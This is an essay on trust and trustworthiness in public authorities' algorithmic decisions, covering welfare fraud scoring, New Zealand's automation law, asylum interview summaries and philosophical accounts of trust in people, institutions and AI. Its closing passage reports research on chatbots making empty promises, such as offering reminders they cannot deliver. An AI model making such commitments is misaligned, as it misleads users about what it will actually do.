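# Trust and Trustworthiness in Algorithmic Decision-Making by Public Authorities

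## How public authorities automate decisions, and what alignment means there

Public authorities decide who receives a pension, whose tax return is checked further, who may stay in the country and who is detained before trial. Software now makes some of these decisions and helps to prepare others. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or gives an official a score or recommendation for one. Algorithmic decision-making (ADM) is the use of such systems, whether they decide alone or only advise. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, uses the phrase "automated decision-making" more narrowly, for decisions made without human involvement, and New Zealand's welfare law uses it in nearly the same way.

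Anyone who depends on such a decision has to trust the agency, the official who handles the file, the firm that wrote the software, or (some would say) the software itself. Researchers study which of them deserves that trust and how an outsider could tell.

### The software and its two routes to the citizen

The oldest systems run on hand-written rules. Programmers turn a statute or policy manual into conditions, for instance that an applicant over 65 with ten years' residence gets a certain rate. The same facts always give the same answer, and an auditor can trace that answer back to the rule that produced it. If a rule misstates the law, the error affects everyone the rule is applied to.

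Other systems learn a score from data. Developers feed a program thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the program finds statistical patterns that link the details of a case to its outcome. For a new case, it returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a claim contains an error. Nobody writes the rule that produces this number. The interdisciplinary review *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) stresses that this leaves developers of neural networks, the most widely used learned systems, able to measure how often the networks are right but without a mathematical guarantee that any particular output is correct.

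In *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision*, Andrews (2022) proposes that any Australian public-sector system that produces a decision about a person should run on rules, or at least have its outputs tested against rules, because learned systems can give different answers to the same inputs over time. A scoring model will usually return the same score for the same data until someone retrains it, so this description of the technology is a little too strong. But agencies do retrain their models, and two people with identical files can then be treated differently a month apart.

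Language models are the newest tools. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a request, so an agency can use one to summarise a long file or draft part of a decision. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot for case outlines and lists of disputed issues, which can then be used to fill in a decision template. Their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis.

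The output of a public authority's software goes either straight to the citizen, as when a program calculates a benefit and sends the letter, or to an official, who considers it along with other information and then decides. A single agency often uses both routes, sometimes within one case.

### One claim, from form to letter

In an invented example, Dana works irregular shifts in a warehouse and applies for housing support. The agency's software begins by collecting her answers on the form, her tax records, and her past addresses. Her latest tax record covers a month with five paydays, so the data already makes her look better off than she is.

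A model trained on several years of audited claims then gives Dana's claim a score of 0.34. If the model is well calibrated, about 34 of every 100 claims with that score contain an error. The agency learns very little about Dana herself from this score. She has changed jobs twice and moved once, and auditors found more errors than average in claims from people with similar histories.

A score doesn't affect how a claim is handled until somebody sets a threshold. The agency receives 10,000 claims a month and its reviewers can check 500, so a manager sends them the 500 with the highest scores. This month that puts the threshold at 0.30, and Dana's score is above it. With fewer reviewers, the agency would have set a higher threshold, and her claim might not have been reviewed. A rules program handles the claims below the threshold, calculating the award and sending the letter without an official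 opening the file. Some correct claims score above the threshold (false positives) and some faulty ones score below it (false negatives). Lowering the threshold catches more faulty claims but also sends more people who did nothing wrong to review.

So Dana's file goes to review. The official who opens it sees the score at the top of the screen and has about fifteen minutes to review the claim. He asks Dana for payslips. The software would close the claim automatically if she didn't answer within twenty days, but she does. He spots the fifth payday and approves the claim. The letter gives the amount, the start date and the appeal procedure, but not the score.

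### Alignment and specification

Alignment is the fit between what a system does and the purposes and values it is meant to serve. For a public authority, those purposes and values come from the law and ultimately from the public. Specification means stating a purpose or value precisely enough that a program can follow it or a test can check for it.

Housing support is meant, roughly, to help people on low incomes keep their homes. A program cannot apply that purpose directly, so somebody had to turn "low income" into a figure from the tax record, and somebody else had to turn "claims that need a closer look" into "claims that resemble those in which auditors once found errors". Both programs could run without a bug, and the agency could still turn away a person the law was supposed to help. That would be a failure of alignment, which can happen even when the software has no intentions of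 its own.

Officials also work with imperfect rules, and many apply them rigidly, but an official who meets an unusual case can stop and ask what the rule is for. A program applies its developers' interpretation of the rule to every file in the country on the same day.

### What is different when the state decides

Lahusen and colleagues point out that public authorities are often the only provider of a service, have privileged access to personal data, and make decisions that bind the people concerned. Banks and insurers also score people, and a bad score from a bank can do real damage, but the customer can try another bank, while someone turned down by the welfare office has no alternative. A refusal or a tax demand also changes a person's legal position, and it stands until a reviewer or a court sets it aside.

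Governments can enforce their decisions by fining people, seizing their assets or locking them up. Andrews thinks this is possibly the most important difference between governments and companies like Google or Facebook. People give those companies a great deal of personal data, she argues, but the companies cannot imprison anyone or take their children away.

Because people cannot switch to another authority, an ordinary check on bad software is also missing. A company loses money if its system keeps rejecting good customers, but a benefit agency whose system keeps rejecting valid claims loses no customers and may appear to be saving money in the short run. Correction has to come from appeals, courts, auditors, journalists and elections, most of which are slow.

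Regulation is also harder because the state writes the rules for automated decision systems and is one of the bodies that must follow them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places strict requirements on high-risk uses, including some by the governments that negotiated it. A government that wants cheaper administration therefore has a stake in how demanding the rules are.

### Judging the system together with its surroundings

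For these reasons, Lahusen and colleagues assess the alignment of a combination of three parts rather than of the software alone: the application that developers build for an authority, the administrative practice that determines what the authority uses it for and how, and the regulation that permits and limits that use. They call this combination "AI-governance" and ask how well the whole fits the values of the society it serves. They see trust as one of those values, and also as something that a working society needs and produces.

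Dana's case shows why the parts should be judged together. An engineer could improve the model and she might still be flagged, because the threshold depends on how many reviewers the agency employs. A careful reviewer could not have helped her if she had been in hospital when the request for payslips arrived and the rules let the software close the claim. A strict law requiring "human review" would help little if the agency allowed two minutes for it.

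The word "alignment" is useful here because it draws attention to choices made before an official takes a decision. Administrative law mostly looks at the decision afterwards, but many of the choices that settled Dana's case (the income figure, the training data, the threshold) were made months before she applied, and some of the people who made them would not have thought they were deciding anything about benefits. A lawyer might object that courts have long asked whether offices serve the purposes of the law, and that "alignment" adds little more than a fashionable word. The objection has some merit. The paper reviews other people's findings and does not test its own framework on a case.

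### Automated decisions in 2026

Nobody has a full count of these systems, partly because authorities do not always disclose them. In October 2025, Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to use ADM. According to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*, four of them (17 per cent) disclosed their use of ADM in the information they must publish, and ten did not mention ADM there at all. Some of those ten may not use ADM, but citizens cannot tell which.

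New Zealand has been much more open about its plans. The New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* concerns the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and pensions. Under the earlier law, the ministry could automate decisions only on a short list of matters. The bill removes that list and lets the ministry approve an automated system to make "any decision" under the provisions it covers, with "appropriate safeguards". It defines an automated decision as one made without substantial human involvement. Parliament passed the bill under urgency on 29 May 2026, with no select committee hearings or public submissions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* makes this one of its main complaints. The bill received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security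 (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the official page on its progress. The first changes took effect on 1 July, others followed on 4 September, and those on medical evidence are due on 30 November.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) covers yearly reviews of two benefits for people who raise other people's children. The software the ministry has switched on so far identifies clients who are exempt from review, continues the benefit when a client confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it when a client does not reply in time. It follows hand-written rules and uses no learned score or language model, although the press described it as AI making benefit decisions. The suspension rule is still serious for families, because a client who does not reply may have moved or be in hospital and still be entitled to the benefit.

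In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, promised that the software would make only straightforward decisions that require no discretion. The bill's explanatory note describes a wider power without that limit. The detailed safeguards belong in a standard that the ministry must keep in force and that must cover accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, among other topics. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission on the standard, but it approves both the standard and the systems itself, so it oversees its own use of automation.

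In the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), officials report that the Privacy Commissioner's office supports the stronger safeguards but remains concerned about the breadth of the power. They expect the wider package that includes the bill to save a net NZ$158 million over five years. Only one measure in the bill itself saves money, about NZ$20.5 million. Under that measure, the ministry will drop a child from a caregiver's benefit at 18 unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and in education. The saving therefore depends on a default that legislators chose and the software carries out.

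In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, the Green Party's spokesperson, Menéndez March (2026), objected that a computer cannot weigh what a refusal does to someone's life, and drew a comparison with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that charged welfare recipients with debts they did not owe. The ministry, however, promises that a person will handle every review of an automated decision. In August the Public Service Association's union statement *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts mean* (2026) pointed to benefits that the ministry had wrongly suspended after an earlier law change, and warned of worse to come with more automation. But by the union's own account, people processed that change while swamped by a backlog of paperwork. This is evidence that the ministry is short of staff, which is a worry for human oversight,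 but it doesn't show that the software makes mistakes.

Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister, Norris (2026), said the tool became operational on 27 April 2026 and stressed that it cannot decide a claim and that officials must still read all the evidence. In the pilot, officials with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete.

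In live use, Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report based on ministerial answers and freedom-of-information replies. The report adds that claimants do not learn that the office has used the tool. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its reading of the documents is hardly neutral. In a blog post, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or about 22 per cent, failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is hard to say how bad a failed summary was. The pilot figure came from a process in which a specialist reviewed the model's output before it reached the official, a step missing from nearly all live cases.

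Australia has gone furthest in taking decisions away from the officials who carry out assessments. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about older people who need care, and a mandatory tool has used it to assign a funding class that the assessors could not override. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, from July 2026, reports 834 requests for internal review, but an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of classifications. In response to the complaints, the Senate passed a bill that would restore the assessors' power to overrule the tool, though the lower house had yet to vote on it. The government's own bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that includes the exercise of discretion, which New Zealand's minister promised to leave to people.

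## Trust, reliance and confidence

Dana, the invented claimant, now gets her housing support. To keep it, she has to confirm her income on the agency's website every six months, and the software suspends the payment if she misses the date. The agency no longer accepts paper forms, and no other body pays housing support. Dana has always confirmed on time. Her record is consistent with trusting the system, but it would look the same if she checked every payment against her own sums and expected to find mistakes. A manager looking at the usage figures might still report that claimants trust the new system.

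Trust means accepting vulnerability to another party in the expectation that it will do what it has committed or is obliged to do. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will behave in a certain way, without considering what it owes. Compliance means doing what a rule demands, and requires no expectation. Dana complies, but philosophers and social scientists disagree about what more she would need to trust.

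### From reliance to trust

Most of the modern debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from relying on their habits. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier argues that if he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, in her account, depends on another's good will. As a first approximation, she defines it as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will (or lack of good will).

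*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses Baier's phrase "betrayed, or at least let down" to correct the many later philosophers who concluded from her work that every breach of trust is a betrayal. The milder "let down" suits public administration better. If Dana's money comes three days late, the agency has let her down, but it would be strange to call this a betrayal.

Baier also saw that people can still rely on something they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people may still have to buy their food there. They now count on security guards to deter poisoners, rather than on their neighbours' good will as before. Similarly, if Dana thinks the agency pays correctly only because auditors would otherwise intervene, she relies on it without trusting it.

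A claimant may not need good will from a benefit agency in order to trust it. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* recounts the philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor purely for his professionalism. Katherine Hawley therefore replaced good will with commitment. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses her example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but nobody promised him any, so this does not count as trust.

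Distrust also presupposes a commitment that the distrustful person does not count on the other to meet. Metapsychology's review of Hawley's book *How To Be Trustworthy* explains that an unreliable person is not automatically untrustworthy.

This account fits public authorities well, because statutes and award letters spell out what they have committed to do. Dana trusts the agency if she believes it is committed to paying her on the first of the month and relies on that when she signs a lease. If she believes in the commitment but keeps a month's rent aside in case, she distrusts the agency at least a little. If she doesn't see the payment as a commitment at all, she neither trusts nor distrusts the agency. The account is weaker when the agency correctly applies a harsh rule. The agency has kept its legal commitments, but Dana may still feel that nobody there cared what happened to her, which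 is closer to what Baier had in mind.

The political scientist Russell Hardin called trust "encapsulated interest". As *Trust‐Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025) summarises his definition, A trusts B on some matter when A believes that B counts A's interests among his own because he wants to stay on good terms with A. Friends and regular suppliers easily meet this condition. A national agency with thousands of claimants has little reason to care about staying on good terms with Dana. A local official who might meet her at the school gate has slightly more reason, but it disappears when software takes over his role. On Hardin's view, Dana would probably be mistaken to trust the agency, though she could still have good grounds to rely on it.

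Psychologists usually follow the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, for whom people trust someone when they are willing to let that person's conduct harm them because they expect him or her to do some particular thing. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) draws on this tradition to distinguish judging a party trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it, which researchers often mix up. These can differ even when people are free to choose. In a cross-cultural study the paper cites, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Dana has no choice about using the website, so her logins are even weaker evidence of her willingness to rely on it.

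Nguyen's own account differs most from the others, because it does not require the trusted thing to be a person. He argues that an unquestioning attitude, which people can take towards a climbing rope or the ground, is one form of trust alongside the others. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but keeps testing it. On a pavement she walks and thinks about other things, and if it gives way her reaction is sharper than disappointment. Dana saved a screenshot of each confirmation in her first year but no longer does. By Nguyen's standard she has moved from mere reliance to trust, whatever she believes about the agency's commitments. An agency should be wary of aiming for this kind of trust, since a claimant who has stopped checking will not notice when the software miscounts her paydays.

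### Confidence, and the claimant who cannot leave

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Luhmann (2000) distinguishes confidence from trust by whether people consider alternatives. People are confident that politicians will try to avoid war and that cars will not leave the road. They do not weigh alternatives, partly because they would not know what else to do. Trust begins when a person could have acted otherwise, for example by not buying a used car or not hiring a babysitter. People blame outside causes when their confidence is disappointed, but when their trust is disappointed they have to consider their own part in it and may regret their choice. Luhmann adds that trust is needed only where the possible harm exceeds the hoped-for gain, because otherwise a simple calculation would be enough.

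He thought that taking part in large systems such as the economy or politics requires confidence and not trust, since nobody can opt out of them. He was writing about whole societies rather than benefit software, but his distinction supplies the main premise for an argument that Dana cannot trust the agency at all:

1. A person trusts only if she chooses to take a risk that she could have declined.
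2. She can decline a risk only if she has some other course of action that she could bear.
3. Dana has no such course. One agency pays housing support, it deals with claimants only through its software, and without the money she loses her flat.
4. So Dana does not trust the agency, however calm she feels about it. Either she has confidence in it or she merely submits.

The argument is valid, but each premise can be disputed. The second is stricter than anything in Luhmann. He accepts that people can often avoid a risk only by giving up the benefit that comes with it. He also allows that a patient with practically no alternative to seeing a doctor may still regard the visit as her own choice, in which case it counts as trust. A defender can answer that a choice between the website and the street is not a real choice. That seems right about Dana, but the premise then needs a standard for what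 a person can bear, and Luhmann does not supply one.

Baier gives a reason to reject the first premise. Infants trust their parents without choosing either the parents or the trust. Adults cannot trust at will either, and saying "Trust me!" reassures only people who already trust the speaker. If nobody trusts by choosing to, a lack of choice cannot rule trust out. Baier also observes that infants are extremely vulnerable whether or not they trust, and the same is true of Dana. Trusting the agency would not make her more vulnerable to it, though it would change how she lives with that vulnerability.

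The objection that no state should want the trust of infants concerns the quality of that trust and doesn't show that it is missing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question of when trust is warranted covers several matters, including whether trust is justified and whether the conditions for it exist. The no-exit argument is meant to show that those conditions do not exist, but it may be stronger as an argument that Dana's trust would have poor grounds.

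People may come to trust an authority because they cannot avoid dealing with it. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025), a Finnish review of research on automated welfare, draws on psychological work about people who face administrative procedures they cannot understand. Such people may feel insecure and compensate for their lack of power and knowledge by trusting the authorities excessively and without good reason. The reviewers suggest that the least powerful claimants probably do the same with automated systems. This is conjecture, because none of the studies they reviewed directly asked vulnerable groups how far they trust automation.

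The third premise overlooks the choices that Dana still has. Suppose back trouble has reduced her working hours. Telling the agency might entitle her to more money, but it might also trigger a review that delays her rent money. She doesn't have to tell the agency, so if she does, she takes a risk she could have avoided, and she could lose more than she stands to gain. This meets Luhmann's conditions for trust. She can also decide whether to appeal against a decision, though an appeal is an ambiguous sign of trust because it shows some faith in the reviewer but little in the first decision. She can cooperate with an official more than the rules require or answer only what he asks, and she can vote. Luhmann thought that elections turn political confidence into trust to some extent, "at least if your party wins". People without a vote, such as the asylum seekers whose interviews the Home Office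 summarises by machine, do not have that option.

A person who cannot opt out of dealing with an authority can still trust it, and she shows that trust by doing more than the minimum required. Automation can reduce the opportunities to do this. According to a study that Parviainen and colleagues review, Norway automatically pays child benefit to parents whom its software identifies as eligible using the national resident register. These parents never apply or disclose anything, so they have little occasion to trust anyone. Few of them would give up that convenience. The system also missed some eligible people, including single parents, who had to apply manually.

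Luhmann expected people who lose confidence to feel alienated but go on taking part because they must, and people who lose trust to hold back wherever they can, for instance by putting off seeing a doctor. If Dana loses confidence in the agency, she will still click the button every six months, but if she loses trust, she will keep quiet about her back. An agency that wants to know whether claimants trust it would therefore learn more from what they volunteer than from how many of them log in.

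### Whom Dana trusts, and with what

Baier treats trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another with something she cares about. The trusted party can be a person, a firm or a nation, and usually has some discretion within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps those limits, even if he acts out of good will. Dana might trust the official to judge her payslips fairly, and the agency to keep her address private, without trusting the software to handle a month with five paydays. If the agency passed her payslips to a debt collector, it would likewise overstep its limits, even if it had always paid her correctly.

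Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust software. Many hold that people can only rely on a program, because it has neither good will nor commitments. Whether a machine could deserve trust is a separate question. Nguyen thinks people can at least take the unquestioning attitude towards software, and he denies that this always comes down to trusting its makers. A climber with an old rope needs to know how that particular rope has been used, which she cannot learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. Benefit software that programmers have patched through ten years of law changes is somewhat like that rope.

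Hawley's account is more helpful when something goes wrong. The agency undertook to pay Dana the right amount, and that commitment stands whether a clerk, a rules program or a contractor's model calculates it. If the computer gets the amount wrong, the agency has still broken its commitment. Hawley was sceptical about the idea of trusting groups, but a claimant can hardly do without it when she doesn't know who inside the agency was responsible.

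People who trust an institution often trust the tools it uses. Rannisto and Vainionpää cite a review of criticisms of the EU's AI Act which suggests that citizens' trust in AI is really trust in the organisations that use it. In their fieldwork on how Finns deal with algorithmic public services, one citizen asked how the new technologies could uphold the trust people already had. The researchers also describe a "quiet" form of trust that is habitual and mostly unnoticed. It gives way to deliberate thought when people become uncertain.

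In this way, gaining or losing trust in the software can affect trust in the institution. One wrong suspension might make Dana think about the software for the first time, then about who bought it and whether anyone at the agency checks it. Parviainen and colleagues warn that scandals can turn people against the public administration and the institutions of the welfare state, as well as the systems. Distrust does not always spread that far. Luhmann points out that people can think badly of bureaucracy in general but well of the officials they have met, and he suggests that these good experiences may protect confidence in the wider system. Automation removes many of these meetings, so a software failure probably does more damage to an agency whose claimants have never dealt with a helpful person there.

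Some complaints belong with the legislature. For example, a New Zealand caregiver who loses money because of the new default for 18-year-olds may have reason to trust the program completely while having no trust in the politicians.

### The state's trust in its citizens

Citizens also make declarations that the state has to accept or check. Parviainen and colleagues therefore define institutional trust as a two-way relationship, in which citizens voluntarily accept government by public authorities and the authorities take on obligations to them. Their model has four dimensions, each of which can be trust or distrust: policymakers' attitudes to automated systems and to citizens, and citizens' attitudes to automated systems and to policymakers and public institutions. The reviewers worry most about governments that trust their software too much while trusting citizens too little.

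They tried the model on ten studies published between 2017 and 2022. One concerned Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality that automated decisions on social benefits with a system its developers named Ernst. Some of the developers admitted they had difficulty understanding how the algorithm worked, yet they seemed to trust it to make decisions. This looks like what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude, even though questioning the system was part of the developers' job.

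The evidence on policymakers' distrust of citizens is much thinner. Only one of the ten studies, by Ranerup and Henriksen on Swedish social assistance, deals with it explicitly. In that case, an official report criticised public agencies for trusting citizens too little and designing their controls as if most people cheated. Automation was meant to help correct this. Applicants had to submit extensive documentation under the old procedure, and officials said that the new system increased their confidence in applicants. A caseworker still judged whether each applicant was willing to accept job offers. Parviainen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that distrust of citizens is a strong driver of automation, although they concede that they can only speculate about motives for Robodebt and for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Their model is useful for deciding what to ask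 about a new system, but their claim about governments' motives goes beyond their evidence.

Fraud scoring arguably expresses distrust of claimants, whatever the agency's motives. To trust claimants is to accept what they declare unless there is a reason for doubt. An agency that runs a fraud model over every claim looks for reasons to doubt before any claimant has given one. On this argument, it expresses distrust of everyone it scores, including the large majority it then pays without delay. Bodó and Weigl (2025) come close to this argument in *The Frameworks of Trust and Trustlessness Around Algorithmic Control Technologies*, where they describe how algorithmic systems reduce the complexity of a person's trustworthiness to scores such as fraud risk indicators.

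The agency can reply that checking people is compatible with trusting them. Dana's agency pays most claims without a review, so in Hawley's terms it relies on most claimants to have met their commitment to declare honestly. Scoring may also spare them the paperwork that the old Swedish procedure required from everyone. The agency can add that if it is sensible for citizens to monitor a government they trust, the government may also monitor citizens it trusts.

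That reply works well for a random draw of files, which implies nothing about the people in it, but less well for Dana's score, which reflected other people's errors that she had no control over. It also matters whether the model is used to find underpayments as well as overpayments. An agency that searches for both is looking for mistakes, including its own. If it searches only for overpayments, it treats claimants as the only people who might be at fault. The argument is convincing against scoring that targets only overpayments, but not against all scoring, because it would then apply to ordinary auditing too.

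Parviainen and colleagues draw on a study of Universal Credit to raise the concern that growing demands on claimants reverse the usual order, in which the administration answers to citizens. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* reports that two researchers read all the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its general legislation on automated decisions and found citizens' views conspicuously absent.

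In a 2022 policy brief that Bodó and Weigl quote, Amsterdam's mayor and city secretary acknowledged that since the 1980s, governments run like businesses had come to see citizens as self-interested people "who cannot be trusted and therefore must be checked". They promised that the city would take the first step and assume that its residents were of good will. The brief is a statement of intent, so it cannot show that residents trusted the city more as a result. But it is reasonable for the city to go first, because it can check its residents far more easily than they can check the city.

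## Trustworthiness, and whether a machine can have it

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust depends on what a person knows and fears, so it may not match how trustworthy the party is. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified.

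The opposite mistake is to withhold trust from someone who deserves it, often out of prejudice. Software can encourage this too. Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A doctor who sees a high score may doubt an honest patient's account of her pain. The official who saw 0.34 at the top of his screen when he opened Dana's file could have made the same mistake.

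Gaining trust and deserving it are therefore separate tasks for a public authority. People can come to trust a bad system because of a good publicity campaign, or lose trust in a sound one after a single news story.

Trustworthiness also comes in degrees. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) divides it, as psychologists usually do, into ability, benevolence and integrity, and adds that these can vary independently. For example, an agency may calculate every payment correctly but care little about the people it pays.

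### Three lists of qualities

Lahusen and colleagues collect the qualities that researchers have named for persons, public institutions and AI systems. For institutions they draw on the political scientists Levi and Stoker. Grouped by subject, the three lists look like this:

| Subject | Persons | Public institutions | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | competence, predictability | competence, reliability, effectiveness | reliability, robustness, safety |
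| Motives and principles | benevolence, integrity | – | – |
| Openness to scrutiny | – | transparency, accountability | transparency, interpretability, explainability, accountability |
| Just results | – | justice, general welfare | fairness |
| A say for those affected | – | democratic participation | – |

Only competence appears in all three, under various names. Explainability has no counterpart among the qualities of people, probably because anyone can ask a person for reasons. Participation appears only for institutions, although a claimant might well want a say in how an agency designs its software.

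Some words that appear in both columns also change meaning between them. An accountable agency answers to courts and parliament and can pay compensation, whereas an accountable program keeps records that allow someone else to answer for its decisions. Computer scientists sometimes list "integrity" too, but in computing the word usually means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system, which has little to do with honesty.

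Other researchers, such as Harper and Weber (2023), do consider an institution's motives. In *Fiduciary Responsibility*, they use a sociological theory which holds that the public trusts institutions it sees as competent, honest and concerned for citizens' welfare. They call the honesty component fiduciary responsibility. However, the theory deals with perceptions, which an agency could improve through skilful publicity, so it explains why people trust an agency but not whether they should.

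*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute heads at George Washington University, traces the disagreement over "trustworthy AI" to four outlooks. Technocrats treat trust as something to measure, while others see it as a social contract, a matter of who holds power, or ordinary practical checking. These differences may explain why an engineer can certify a benefit system as trustworthy and a claimants' adviser can deny that it is, with both being honest.

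### The argument that machines can only be reliable

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which ask for trustworthiness from the technology itself as well as from the people and organisations around it. One of the group's own members, Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind such objections in three steps, which come to roughly this:

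1. To deserve trust, a party must be capable of goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or of taking on commitments and answering for them.
2. AI systems are capable of neither.
3. So AI systems cannot deserve trust. At best they are reliable.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends both premises. To support the claim that trust involves motives, Ryan borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would not call him trustworthy. Ryan argues that theorists who define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do would have to count this employer as trusted, and that they are really describing reliance.

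Ryan argues that a machine can have neither goodwill nor commitment. A programmer can give a system goals and make it imitate concern, but nothing matters to the system, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Commitment requires a party that understands what it has been entrusted with, can refuse an immoral task, and can fairly be blamed afterwards. Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Tavani, who imagined a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani said he would feel let down, but he conceded that the robot could not have betrayed him, since its program left it no alternative. The software that suspends Dana's payment when she misses a date has no alternative either, so it cannot betray her.

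On this argument, AI systems are not untrustworthy either. A corrupt official is untrustworthy, but Zanotti and colleagues explain that, for these critics, calling a program trustworthy or untrustworthy is like giving a number a colour. Ryan limits his case to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and leaves aside future machines with general human abilities.

### Replies on behalf of the machine

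Some philosophers think machines have enough agency to be trusted. According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues use the example of the Berlin key, which cannot be removed from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to enforce a house rule, they attribute a minimal kind of agency to it, and they do the same for AI. Chen argues that AI systems derive a kind of intention from the people who build them. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can bear the responsibility that trust involves. The key example gives good reason to share their doubt, since a public authority's paper form would have agency by the same standard, and people don't consider forms to be candidates for trust.

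Ferrario and colleagues give an account of trust that doesn't require motives. Their "simple trust" is close to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. For example, a doctor who has tested a diagnostic system for a while stops checking it. Critics ask why this is more than reliance, since people rely on plenty of things without monitoring them. A bigger problem is that simple trust doesn't show that a machine is trustworthy, because it describes the doctor's state of mind, and a doctor can just as easily stop checking a bad system.

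An account based on function does better. Nickel (2022), as Durán and Pozzi present him, considers a clinician who hands part of her discretion to a system and expects it to work as it should, given its purpose. The system's developers are obliged to make it work that way. This explains how a pension program can be said to have to pay pensions correctly, without supposing that the program has promised anything. But it leaves unclear whether the clinician trusts the system or its makers. Sutrop says that trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. Ryan has already answered a similar point by arguing that a company that releases a product it cannot fully control is still responsible for releasing it.

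Durán and Pozzi also quote an earlier paper by Nickel, Franssen and Kroes, who concluded that any workable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ significantly from the one that applies to people. Zanotti and colleagues accept this and propose a separate notion for AI. As with trust between people, the trusted thing must be reliable, reliability alone is not enough, and the person who trusts is exposed to a risk. What is needed beyond reliability is moral obligation or good motives in the case of people, and qualities such as fairness, transparency, respect for human autonomy and human oversight in the case of AI.

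Their best evidence that reliability is not enough is skin cancer detection software, which often matched or outperformed doctors in tests, although some programs did markedly worse on dark skin. Durán and Pozzi give a cruder example, a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of faces with 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure held up, a judge who sentenced people based on the curve of their mouths would deny them due process.

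Zanotti and colleagues preserve the phrase "trustworthy AI" but leave the critics' position largely intact. Most of what makes such a system "trustworthy" is the work of people, who have to choose representative data and oversee the system. Ryan could accept all these requirements and still prefer to call the result reliable and fair.

If trust means expecting a party to do what it has undertaken or owes, a program cannot be trusted, because it owes nothing. This conclusion follows from the chosen definition rather than from any discovery about machines. But there is a practical reason to define trust this way. Durán and Pozzi cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who warns that companies will try to escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. A benefit agency might be tempted to do the same, even though a claimant cannot recover lost rent from a program.

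### When the machine makes a promise

The premise that machines take on no commitments seems less obvious with language models, because they produce promises in ordinary language. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. The paper calls such a promise empty when nothing in the system's tools or set-up could carry it out.

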